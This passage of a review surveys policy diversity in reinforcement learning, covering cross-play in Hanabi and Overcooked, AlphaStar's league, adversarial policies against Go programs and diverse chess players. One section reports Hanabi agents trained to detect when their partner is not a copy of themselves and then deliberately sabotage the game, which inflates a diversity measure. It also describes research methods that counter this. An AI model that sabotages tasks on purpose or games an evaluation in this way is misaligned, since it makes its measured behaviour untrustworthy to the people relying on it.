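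| Method | Average return | Diversity (joint torques) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (ordinary training) | 5,299 | not reported |
| Masood and Doshi-Velez's method | 5,191 | 0.12 |
| DvD (joint training, action-based) | 4,498 | 0.40 |
| Kumar and colleagues' method | 4,253 | 0.01 |
| SIPO, Wasserstein version | 3,763 | 0.71 |
| SIPO, RBF version | 3,508 | 0.53 |
| RSPO | 1,455 | 0.53 |

The most diverse set scores 29% lower than ordinary PPO, but most of this gap probably comes from something in the training other than the diversity constraint. The first policy in that set had no diversity constraint, yet it averaged only 3,909. The other three averaged 3,715, which is 5% less.

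In the RBF version, the drop in reward from seeking diversity is much clearer. The first policy scored 4,864, while the other three averaged 3,057, or 37% less. Each new policy had to differ from more earlier ones, and each scored lower than the one before.

The table also shows that methods differ in how much return they lose for a given amount of diversity. RSPO's policies are as diverse as those from the RBF version of SIPO but earn less than half the return. Kumar and colleagues' method earns about a fifth less than PPO and produces almost no diversity on this measure. When Fu and colleagues used camera images for the Wasserstein version's diversity measure, with a different training setup, the average return was about 4,400 and the diversity was 0.62. The third policy in that set earned within 1% of the first, although its return varied a lot between runs.

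### Four ordinary seeds

Any method that searches for diversity should have to beat the simplest alternative, training several ordinary policies with different seeds. This needs no diversity measure or extra settings, and the policies can be trained in parallel. Fu and colleagues included this comparison in three football scenarios, with four policies in each set. The table gives the average number of distinct strategies, followed by the win rate.

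| Scenario | SIPO, RBF version | SIPO, Wasserstein version | Ordinary training, four seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper | 3.0 (93%) | 3.0 (82%) | 2.7 (92%) |
| Counter-attack, full teams | 3.3 (70%) | 3.0 (41%) | 1.7 (50%) |
| Corner kick, full teams | 2.7 (72%) | 3.0 (56%) | 2.0 (71%) |

With three attackers, the difference between 3.0 and 2.7 is tiny. Each figure is an average over three repetitions, so the totals are nine strategies and eight. The ordinary policies also won more often than those from the Wasserstein version.

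This is roughly what chance would produce if training had four strategies to choose from and picked each equally often. The expected number of different strategies among n seeds would be

$$4\left(1 - 0.75^{\,n}\right)$$

which is 2.7 for four seeds and 3.8 for ten. Adding seeds would soon stop helping, because most would repeat a known strategy. With ten policies, the Wasserstein version found 5.7 strategies on average. Fu and colleagues did not run ten ordinary seeds, so this calculation has to stand in for the missing comparison.

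Repeating training with different random seeds is a less effective way to find different policies when training strongly favours one solution. If a strategy appears in 1% of runs, it takes about 69 runs to have an even chance of seeing it at least once. Among 512 agents, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found only one that was highly capable and strongly preferred the white gem. All ten of Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, each trained with a different seed, ran past the coin. In the football task with three attackers, SIPO found "one-two" passes, in which two players exchange the ball to get around a defender, in every repetition, while none of the other methods found them in any run.

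The counter-attack scenario gives the strongest evidence for a deliberate search. The RBF version found nearly twice as many strategies as the ordinary seeds. It also won more often (70% against 50%), perhaps because the ordinary runs kept getting stuck on the same mediocre plan.

Fu and colleagues give no diversity score for ordinary PPO on the humanoid, so their results can't be compared with those from changing only the seed. That comparison would be useful because Mania and colleagues saw many gaits from seeds alone. Zhou and colleagues did score ordinary training with different seeds on a similar humanoid, using an action-based diversity measure whose maximum is 1. Policies from different seeds scored 0.965, and those from RSPO scored 0.999. On HalfCheetah, the scores were 0.033 for seeds and 0.359 for RSPO, so whether seeds are enough depends heavily on the task.

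### Who decides that two strategies are distinct

The football results depend on how the researchers measured diversity. Fu and colleagues first used the same measure as in StarCraft, state entropy, which is high when the policies in a set reach many different situations. In the counter-attack scenario, ordinary training with different random seeds had the highest average of all the methods, 0.039, while the two versions of SIPO averaged 0.037 and 0.031.

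The researchers watched recordings and disagreed with the diversity score. In one set of four ordinary policies, the team kept passing to the same player, while in a set from SIPO it used four different passing strategies, yet the ordinary set scored higher. This can happen because small differences in where players shoot from can change the state a lot, whereas an extra pass between two players standing close together hardly changes it.

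Fu and colleagues therefore counted passing routes. They took a winning episode, listed which attacker was closest to the ball at each moment, dropped the moments when the ball was travelling between players and removed immediate repeats. Two policies count as different if the resulting lists differ. This is a sensible definition for football, but they chose it after their first definition gave a ranking they considered wrong, and the new ranking favoured their algorithm.

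Even with a definition, the number of strategies depends on how fine the distinctions are. Fu and colleagues report six distinct strategies among seven policies in the three-attacker task, yet they describe two of the seven as quick pass-and-shoot attacks and another two as one-two passes. Grouping the policies by tactic would give five strategies at most.

Other researchers judge differences between policies by eye from the start. Zhou and colleagues doubted that a suitable measure existed for StarCraft, so they counted the policies that looked different. They found four in four rounds of RSPO and two in four ordinary runs. Zahavy and colleagues published videos instead of using a measure. They report that researchers have not agreed on a single measure, and that some think there should not be one. A viewer can spot differences that a formula would not capture, but can also miss important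 ones, such as how close a leg is to slipping.

Human judgment of similarity can also be the wrong standard. Suppose somebody wants spare routes across the grid in case an obstacle appears. If the obstacle will block a single square, a route just beside the blocked one is as good a spare as a route on the far side. The occupancy-based measure correctly scores these two spares equally, although a person would call the neighbouring routes similar. If a flood will cover a whole corner of the grid, it may block both neighbouring routes and leave only the distant one usable, so state distance is the better guide.

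## Games with partners

When policies have to work as a team, researchers can test how different they are by pairing them and recording the score, without a diversity measure or a person watching. Testing an agent with a copy of itself is called self-play, and testing agents from separate training runs together is called cross-play. Two agents that do equally well in self-play may do very badly in cross-play, because each relies on habits that only its own copies share.

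A wrong guess about the other player can do more harm in cooperation than in competition. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that expects perfect play from its opponent chooses a move that guarantees 3 points, and it gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, an agent that expects perfect play from its partner aims for 8 points, but it gets 1 when the partner does something else.

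### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give a simple example of a habit that doesn't lower the score in self-play. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, the team earns that lever's value, and otherwise nothing. Nine of the levers are worth 1.0 and the tenth is worth 0.9.

An agent that trains with copies of itself can settle on any of the nine better levers, depending on the random seed, and score 1.0 every time. Self-play scores therefore can't distinguish these agents. Two separately trained agents choose the same lever with a probability of 1 in 9, so their cross-play score averages about 0.11.

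An agent that chooses the 0.9 lever earns slightly less in self-play, but it also earns 0.9 with any other agent that reasons the same way, because this is the only lever that differs from the rest. A search for near-optimal policies with a margin of 0.05 would discard this lever, the only choice that works with unfamiliar partners, as it would discard the long tunnel in the maze.

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, changes the training objective to

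$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\,J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\,\big]$$

where J is the expected return of the two players and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. An agent that always pulls one of them now meets a partner that pulls a random one, so it earns 0.11 in training too. The 0.9 lever has no equal to swap places with and still earns 0.9. In experiments with 30 seeds, Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents coordinated on this lever both in training and with one another, while self-play agents failed to coordinate with strangers.

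### Conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a hint token to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The game ends early if the team makes three mistakes.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) explains that hints are too scarce to tell players everything about their cards, so good players also pass on information through their choice of action. Some of the resulting codes are arbitrary. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left.

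*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) describes how self-play creates such codes. Suppose that, by chance, an agent hints blue slightly more often when its partner's first card is playable. The partner learns that playing this card after a blue hint tends to score, which makes the hint more useful, so the agent gives it more often in that situation. Red would have worked just as well, and the agents might settle on it in another training run.

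Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds per design. They then tested every pairing over 10,000 games. The basic method was SAD, the best self-play method for reinforcement learning agents at the time. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
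| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play averages differ by at most 0.16 points, while the cross-play averages differ by up to almost 20. This is grade 3 evidence (nearly equal training scores but unequal results elsewhere), but here the change from training is an unfamiliar partner instead of a bricked-up corridor. In one pair of SAD agents, the first hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

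These agents differed in network design as well as seed, which may have made the clashes worse. Hu and colleagues also paired an older self-play agent with others that differed from it only in seed, and it averaged 20.99 points. But they had picked this agent for its cross-play score, so it was a favourable case. In *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019), an earlier set of independently trained agents scored 20 to 22 points in self-play and 0 to 5 with one another.

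Other-Play shuffles only the colours, so it can't remove arbitrary codes that work the same way however the colours are relabelled. For example, the worst partner among the agents that used Other-Play without the extra task treated any colour hint as an instruction to play the fifth card.

### What a low cross-play score can mean

Cross-play ignores differences in behavior that don't affect the team. For example, swapping the idle defenders of two football teams would leave the score unchanged, even if the defenders press different buttons. Cross-play also relies only on the game's own reward, so nobody has to choose which parts of the state to compare, as state-distance measures require.

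However, a low score doesn't prove that two agents have different strategies. Even if they share every convention, one may occasionally make an unusual move that leads to a situation the other never met in training, and the other may play badly from then on. Hanabi's scoring can exaggerate the effect, because under the rules that Cui and colleagues use, a team that has played 15 cards correctly scores 0 if it then makes its third mistake.

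An agent can also earn a low cross-play score by playing badly on purpose. Cui and colleagues trained agents to score well with themselves and as badly as possible with one particular partner. These agents averaged almost 24 points in self-play and almost 0 with that partner. They had learned to recognise when they were not playing with a copy of themselves and then sabotage the game, so the gap in scores gave a false impression of perfect diversity. To sabotage it, they played between 1.1 and 2.4 cards per game that they already had enough information to know were unplayable.

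Cui and colleagues' own method, ADVERSITY, hides the partner's identity from the agent. It builds on off-belief learning, which at first treats all earlier moves as random, so that a hint can only mean what it literally reveals. Training then proceeds in levels, and at each level the agent interprets earlier moves as if the agent from the level below had made them. At each step, ADVERSITY sometimes assumes instead that the chosen partner made all the earlier moves, and reverses the reward. The probability of this starts at 25% and falls to zero at higher levels. Since the same history can lead to either case, the agent can't tell when to sabotage.

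The next table compares two agents trained to be incompatible with Rank Bot, an agent that favours rank hints.

| Partner | Simple method | ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 23.70 | 24.33 |
| Rank Bot | 0.00 | 2.21 |
| Color Bot, which favours colour hints | 1.09 | 19.84 |
| Clone Bot, which imitates people | 0.80 | 9.95 |
| An off-belief learning agent | 0.52 | 20.57 |

The ADVERSITY agent plays badly with Rank Bot but well with two of the other three partners, so it is much better evidence of a real difference in conventions than an agent that fails with everybody. ADVERSITY agents trained against Rank Bot consistently used colour hints to mark playable cards, which explains why this one plays well with Color Bot.

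*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes the same kind of sabotage and also tries to prevent it by making self-play and cross-play look alike to the agent. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) argues that neither fix is complete. In a small game, it finds that both can select policies that give up a little self-play score to make their cross-play score much worse. Its remedy allows the cross-play score to fall only when this improves the self-play score.

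### Two cooks in one kitchen

Agents also form habits in games without hints. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens and trained separate agents for each.

In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually played as if traffic would go in only one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, during any given part of the job. They kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

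Carroll and colleagues compared these two types of self-play-like agent with one trained alongside a simple model that imitated human players. Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than both other types in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two.

The difference was smaller than in tests with a simulated human. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because real people learn an agent's habits and work around them. The researchers also excluded games in which people hardly tried to cooperate. With those games included, the advantage over ordinary self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

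The imitation also behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so the advantage may come from training in a wider variety of situations, whether or not the imitation resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because agents that planned their moves afresh at each step also did badly with the simulated human, but they could not rule it out.

### Training one agent with many partners

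Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to produce a good partner for people without recording any people for its training. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. They train 32 agents separately in self-play, changing only the seed, and save each one at the start of training, halfway to its final score and at the end.
2. They freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to earn as much as possible with a random one in each episode.

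Partners trained from different seeds follow different conventions, and versions saved at different points in training differ in skill. Since the partners can't change, the new agent has to adapt to them. Strouse and colleagues tested this agent in five Overcooked kitchens and measured the average number of soups the pair delivered.

| Test partner | Trained with all 96 partners | Trained with the 32 finished partners |
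|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

With only 12 partners, from four seeds, the agent still delivered 8.4 soups with the human imitation. So 12 partners of mixed skill were much more useful than 32 experts. This favours the explanation that Carroll and colleagues could not rule out, because clumsy partners lead an agent into many situations that experts avoid. But conventions probably matter too, since increasing the number of seeds from four to 32 raised the score from 8.4 to 10.6, though going up to 128 hardly helped further.

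The results also held with human partners. Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 participants, who each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with any other type of partner, and participants preferred playing with it. The agent split its work between two pots slightly more evenly than people did, while the other agents used one pot much more than the other.

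The choice of training partners limits what such an agent can handle. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, producing worthless mixed soups. The paper recommends training with partners whose preferences are sub-optimal for the game's reward. The earlier dispute about whether to accept sub-optimal strategies also matters here, because a strict minimum reward could exclude partners who behave like real people.

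### How much one policy can do

Fictitious Co-Play shows that a single policy can cope with many partners, since it deploys only one network. But that policy has a memory, which lets it respond differently to different people, and training it required a set of other policies. The policy also has to spend part of the game working out what its partner is doing.

Other-Play avoids the need for a set of policies by steering the agent away from arbitrary choices. This lowers the self-play score by 0.1 points in the lever game. In Hanabi, adding it to the stronger version of SAD lowered the score only from 24.09 to 24.06. But Other-Play has to be given the game's symmetries, which can be computationally hard to find. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gets competitive results without them by training a series of agents, each of which learns to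 play with the one a level below. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar method without success. The newer version trains all the levels at the same time.

An even simpler option is to reward agents for acting more randomly. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) trained Hanabi agents with IPPO, a version of PPO for several players, and varied the weight on the entropy bonus. A weight of 0.01 gave the best self-play score but very low cross-play. A weight of 0.05 lowered self-play slightly and raised cross-play to almost the same level. In two-player games, cross-play between seeds was higher than with three versions of off-belief learning, the previous best. Some of the severe coordination failures between self-play agents may therefore come from a training setting that is easy to change.

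This works only if the game has a good strategy that treats equivalent options alike. It would not solve the lever game, because an entropy bonus strong enough to stop agents from settling on one of the nine better levers would also stop them from settling on the 0.9 lever. Symmetry also can't be used to choose a direction in the ring-shaped kitchen, because clockwise and anticlockwise are equally good and no third direction stands out, so one cook has to follow the other.

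High cross-play scores among agents trained with one method also do little to predict how well those agents will play with partners trained with another. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) found that leading methods for coordinating with strangers performed poorly when their agents were paired with agents trained with different methods. Some newer work therefore focuses on adapting during the game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) trains one agent to infer its partner's strategy and adjust its own. *ConventionPlay* (2026) tests agents with partners that can follow only some conventions, so the agent has to find out which ones.

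### From cross-play to people

An agent that plays well with other programs, which are convenient test partners, can still play poorly with people. In a small test, 20 people from a board game club averaged only 9.15 points with the older self-play agent that averaged 20.99 with its siblings. They averaged 15.75 with Hu and colleagues' best Other-Play agent. Both agents played the same shuffled decks, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15, worse on three and equally well on two. Even so, 45% of its games ended early because the team had made three mistakes.

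Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, made a larger test possible by building simulated human partners from more than 100,000 recorded Hanabi games. They first trained a network to imitate the players, then improved it through self-play with a penalty for departing from the imitation. They tested baselines including off-belief learning, Fictitious Co-Play and an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1, and report that current methods still have significant difficulty. The recordings all come from one website, whose players use a shared collection of conventions. An agent that does well on this test has therefore learned to work with one experienced community, which may not help it much with players outside that community.

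That community also shows that conventions are not a defect in themselves. In the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, people averaged 23.37 points, close to the scores of the best self-play agents. These players can find partners who know the same conventions, whereas a self-play agent's conventions exist only in its own training run.

Recent Overcooked studies report clearer progress with real people. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), an agent that adapts to its partner scored 22% to 47% higher with people than a rival method. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both kitchens and partners during training, and reports better results than existing methods in cross-play, with simulated humans and with people. Carroll and colleagues proposed a similar experiment in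 2019, suggesting that an agent trained on many layouts might have to learn more general ways of coordinating.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested its agents with 40 people and found that scores were generally lower with human partners than between programs, a gap it attributes to differences in the participants' experience of the game. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test how well cross-play rankings predict results with real people. It describes a planned test with 100 participants, who will each play alone and with four types of agent.

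## Games against opponents

In competitive games, an opponent gains from every weakness it finds in a policy, whereas a partner with unfamiliar habits may lower a team's score by accident. Two policies with the same average score can therefore perform very differently against a particular opponent.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Suppose a win earns 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and one policy always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors.

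| Policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Always scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three policies average 0, yet each loses every game to one of the others. A game like this, where A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, is called non-transitive. No ranking of the three policies predicts the winner of every match, so the best choice depends on the opponent.

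A policy's exploitability is a measure of how much it loses to the opponent that suits it worst. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the formula is

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v$$

Here u(σ, π) is opponent σ's average return against policy π, and v is the opponent's average return if both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time. A policy that plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each has an exploitability of 0.1, because an opponent that always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%.

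Cycles can also stop self-play from making progress. An agent that starts with rock and learns to beat its current self switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the previous one in every game, but exploitability stays at 1. Fictitious self-play avoids this by training the agent against all its past versions equally often. The agent still changes its move from time to time, but the mixture of all its versions approaches playing each move one third of the time.

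Plain self-play keeps cycling through the same strategies in some games but not in others. *GARIP* (2026) tests this by freezing an agent at several points in its training and training a new opponent against each frozen copy. In one board game, the new opponents' win rate fell from 52% against early copies to 28% against later ones. In Connect Four, it stayed at 79%.

### Where the cycles are widest

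In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy share the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest at middling skill, where style matters a lot and one style can counter another. It narrows towards the top, where the result depends mostly on skill, and towards the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everybody.

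"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that long games contain enormous cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, two strategies use their early moves to signal identity numbers to each other. Both then look up in a table which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. Noughts and crosses allows any pattern of wins and losses among 47 such strategies, and Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible person would play like this, so the proof doesn't show that such cycles affect ordinary play.

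To find where the cycles are widest, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents for each of several games, using standard search programs with different settings and random seeds. Some of the agents tried to lose. They computed the mixture of agents that was hardest to exploit, set those agents aside as the top layer, and repeated this with the rest. The layers were largest in the middle in games that people play, but kept growing towards the top in Blotto, a game that theorists study.

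The researchers then simulated training with these agents. They started with a group of the weakest and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that could beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling through the same agents, but in almost all the games that people play, groups above a critical size reached the strongest agents. An agent that starts out fairly strong, such as one that has learned from human games, should need fewer training opponents because it begins above the widest part.

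### AlphaStar's league

In a full game of StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight, each seeing only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, an agent that learned the game in a league of changing opponents.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. Its network can also take a summary of a human strategy, such as the first 20 buildings and units to construct. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for winning and penalized it for straying far from human play. In some games it also earned a reward for following a randomly chosen human strategy.

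The league trained 12 agents at once, divided into three types.

| Type | Agents | Training opponents | Restart from the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3, one for each of the game's races | Current main agents in 35% of games, all past players in 50%, and in 15% past main exploiters and main players they can no longer beat | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Current main agents, or sometimes earlier versions if the current ones are too strong | Each time they add a copy to the league |
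| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | With a probability of 25% each time they add a copy |

Main exploiters are trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters are trained to find strategies that nobody in the league can beat. Neither type has to be good in general. Each agent regularly adds a frozen copy of itself to the league, which grew to almost 900 players in 44 days.

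The main agents meet difficult past players more often than easy ones. Agent A faces past player B with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}, \qquad f(x) = (1 - x)^p$$

where $x_B$ is the probability that A beats B, and a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Take p = 2 and three past players that A beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. A then plays them in 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. If an agent beats 99 past players every time but always loses to one, its average win rate is 99%, and equal sampling would give it only one game in 100 against the player it needs to study. This rule gives it nothing else.

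Vinyals and colleagues compared several ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. They measured strength in Elo, a rating in which a larger gap between two players means the stronger one wins more often.

| Opponents of the main agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 |
| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,273 |
| Current version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 |
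| Half plain self-play, half past versions favouring the hardest | 1,540 |
| The same mixture, with main exploiters added to the league | 1,693 |
| The same mixture, with both types of exploiter added | 1,824 |

By Elo rating, plain self-play was almost as good as the mixture and much better than training only against past versions. But the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training, was 46% with plain self-play and 69% to 71% with the other three methods that used no exploiters. An agent can therefore have a good rating and still lose to a version of itself that it used to beat.

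The finished league contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. A cycle counted only if each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. The main agents therefore came close to having a simple ranking, with newer ones beating older ones, although the league they trained in had no such ranking.

Much of the variety came from human data. Without any of it, the Elo rating in the smaller experiment fell from 1,540 to 149. The league also needed a lot of computing power, since each of the 12 agents trained on 32 of Google's specialised processors. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild the league with five agents, which generated training data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed.

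AlphaStar then played anonymously online and outranked 99.8% of ranked human players with each race. It used one main agent per race in these matches, and the exploiters were used only in training. However, as Vinyals and colleagues point out, the matches did not directly test whether someone could find a weakness by playing the same agent repeatedly.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

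Researchers have run that test in Go. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations and learns by self-play, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

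The opponent beat KataGo by leading it into positions that KataGo misjudged. KataGo beats professionals, but this opponent lost to human amateurs. When KataGo searched about 10 million positions per move, the opponent's win rate fell only to 72%.

Wang and colleagues see this as evidence against Go being mostly transitive at high levels of skill. The spinning-top picture may still hold for perfect or nearly perfect players, who would not lose to such tricks. In that case, KataGo is further from perfect play than its record suggests. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled search programs that had not trained to beat any particular player, so their sample could easily miss a specialist like this one. They also warned that cycles might cause more problems for learning algorithms than for people.

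The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it. The programs therefore shared the weakness even though they were trained separately.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was already in use: KataGo's developer had added examples of the problem positions to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they trained a new program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was the cause. They then trained new opponents against each defended program.

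| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defended program | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Example positions in training (version of May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The new attacker that won 81% of its games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defended program searched 4,096 positions per move. The defended program also beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against. But most of the successful new strategies were variations on the original one. People could hardly tell some of these variations apart and found them no harder to counter, but the programs failed to apply what they had learned from one variation to the next.

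Since changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program is unlikely to have its misjudgements exposed in training if its only opponent shares them. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might remove the weakness, because learning to defend against any fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

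In July 2026, KataGo released its first official version to support transformers, describing the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Greater strength alone is not a good reason to expect the weakness to disappear, given the experiment with transformers in Go.

### Ten chess players in one network

A set of policies can help even in a game with few cycles, if the policies have different weaknesses. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained ten versions of AlphaZero to play chess. They share one network, with a code for each player, and together play as many training games as a single AlphaZero would.

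One player trains only to win. Each of the others also gets a bonus for placing its pieces differently from its most similar teammate. The bonus is zero when the difference reaches a chosen size, and it becomes a penalty beyond that so that players don't play worse chess to become more unusual.

The players developed different habits, such as when they castled and which pawns they advanced. With 400 steps of search per move, the amount used in training, they chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position across 3,233 opening positions. With 100,000 steps, the average fell to 1.65. This may be because stronger players have less room for variety, as the spinning-top picture predicts, or because the differences are greatest under the conditions in which training rewarded them.

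The researchers tested the team on puzzles that are hard for chess programs. An ordinary AlphaZero, trained on a smaller budget, solved less than 4% of one set that included positions composed to fool computers. When it could start practice games from those positions, it solved 96%. So the network could represent the solutions, but ordinary self-play rarely led to such positions.

On a new puzzle, all ten players search for a move, and a rule then picks one player without using the answer. The main rule shortlists the players whose estimates of the position are close to the highest and picks the most cautious of them, which guards against overconfidence. On a set of about 200 hard positions, this method with full training solved 9.2% more puzzles than the player trained only to win, but it solved only 1.7% and 0.4% more on two larger sets. It showed no clear gain on the two small sets of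 especially tricky puzzles.

Often a player on the team had the right answer, but the rule picked a different player. Choosing a player before the search would have avoided running ten searches, but it did no better than always using the player trained only to win. Separately trained copies of AlphaZero also solved more puzzles together than one copy did alone, but training three copies takes three times as much compute.

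Games against an ordinary AlphaZero started from 74 openings that gave one side a clear advantage, so that fewer ended in draws.

| Choice of player | Score | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always the player that trained only to win | 54.25% | 30 |
| Player chosen by its results in other games from the same opening | 57.18% | 50 |
| Best player chosen with hindsight | 58.6% | 60 |

More than half of the 50-point gain therefore comes from a single player. Zahavy and colleagues think this player improved because its training games and opponents were more varied. Choosing among the players adds another 20 points. The player that was best overall was not the best in any single opening.

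The researchers chose the player for each game by looking at how all ten had done in the other 499 repetitions of the same opening against the same opponent. A team would rarely have that much information about a new opponent. The 20 extra points show that the players have different strengths, but a team would probably gain less in an ordinary tournament.

### One policy that nobody can beat on average

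In rock-paper-scissors, a single policy can do without a team. If it plays each move with probability one third, it wins, draws and loses equally often, whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a policy with this kind of guarantee:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma) = \min_{\sigma} \max_{\pi} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

In this formula, u(π, σ) is the average return of π against σ, and both players may randomise. The left side is the highest average return that the player choosing π can guarantee against any opponent, and the right side is the lowest to which an opponent can limit that player. Because the two sides are equal, each player has a policy that the other cannot exploit, and together these policies form a Nash equilibrium. If the game is symmetrical, or the players take turns to go first, no opponent can beat an equilibrium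 policy on average, even if the opponent knows the policy.

No set of policies can guarantee a better result than a single equilibrium policy. Suppose one agent always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. If one of them is secretly chosen at random before each game, the team behaves exactly like a single policy that mixes the three moves. In chess and Go, where both players see the whole board and take turns, an equilibrium policy doesn't need to randomise.

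This argument for a single policy is convincing, provided that training gets close enough to the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a small error in the probabilities gives an opponent only a small advantage. In a large game, a policy can play very well in almost every position it normally reaches but very badly in a few others. If those few come up in one self-play game in 1,000, they hardly affect the agent's average score, but an opponent that can reach them every time will win every game.

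Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a Go program, because the game has about 10¹⁷² possible states. Finding an opponent that beats the program proves that it is exploitable, but a failed attempt proves very little, since another opponent might succeed. Proofs that idealised versions of self-play reach an equilibrium therefore give little assurance about a real network.

Approximating an equilibrium can still work well in large games. Programs that use counterfactual regret minimisation have beaten professional poker players. DeepNash, which aims for an equilibrium, plays the board game Stratego, whose game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times the size of Go's. Tseng and colleagues suggest that such methods might find and remove the weakness in Go programs. But KataGo could beat professionals despite this weakness, so beating people doesn't show that a policy is near equilibrium.

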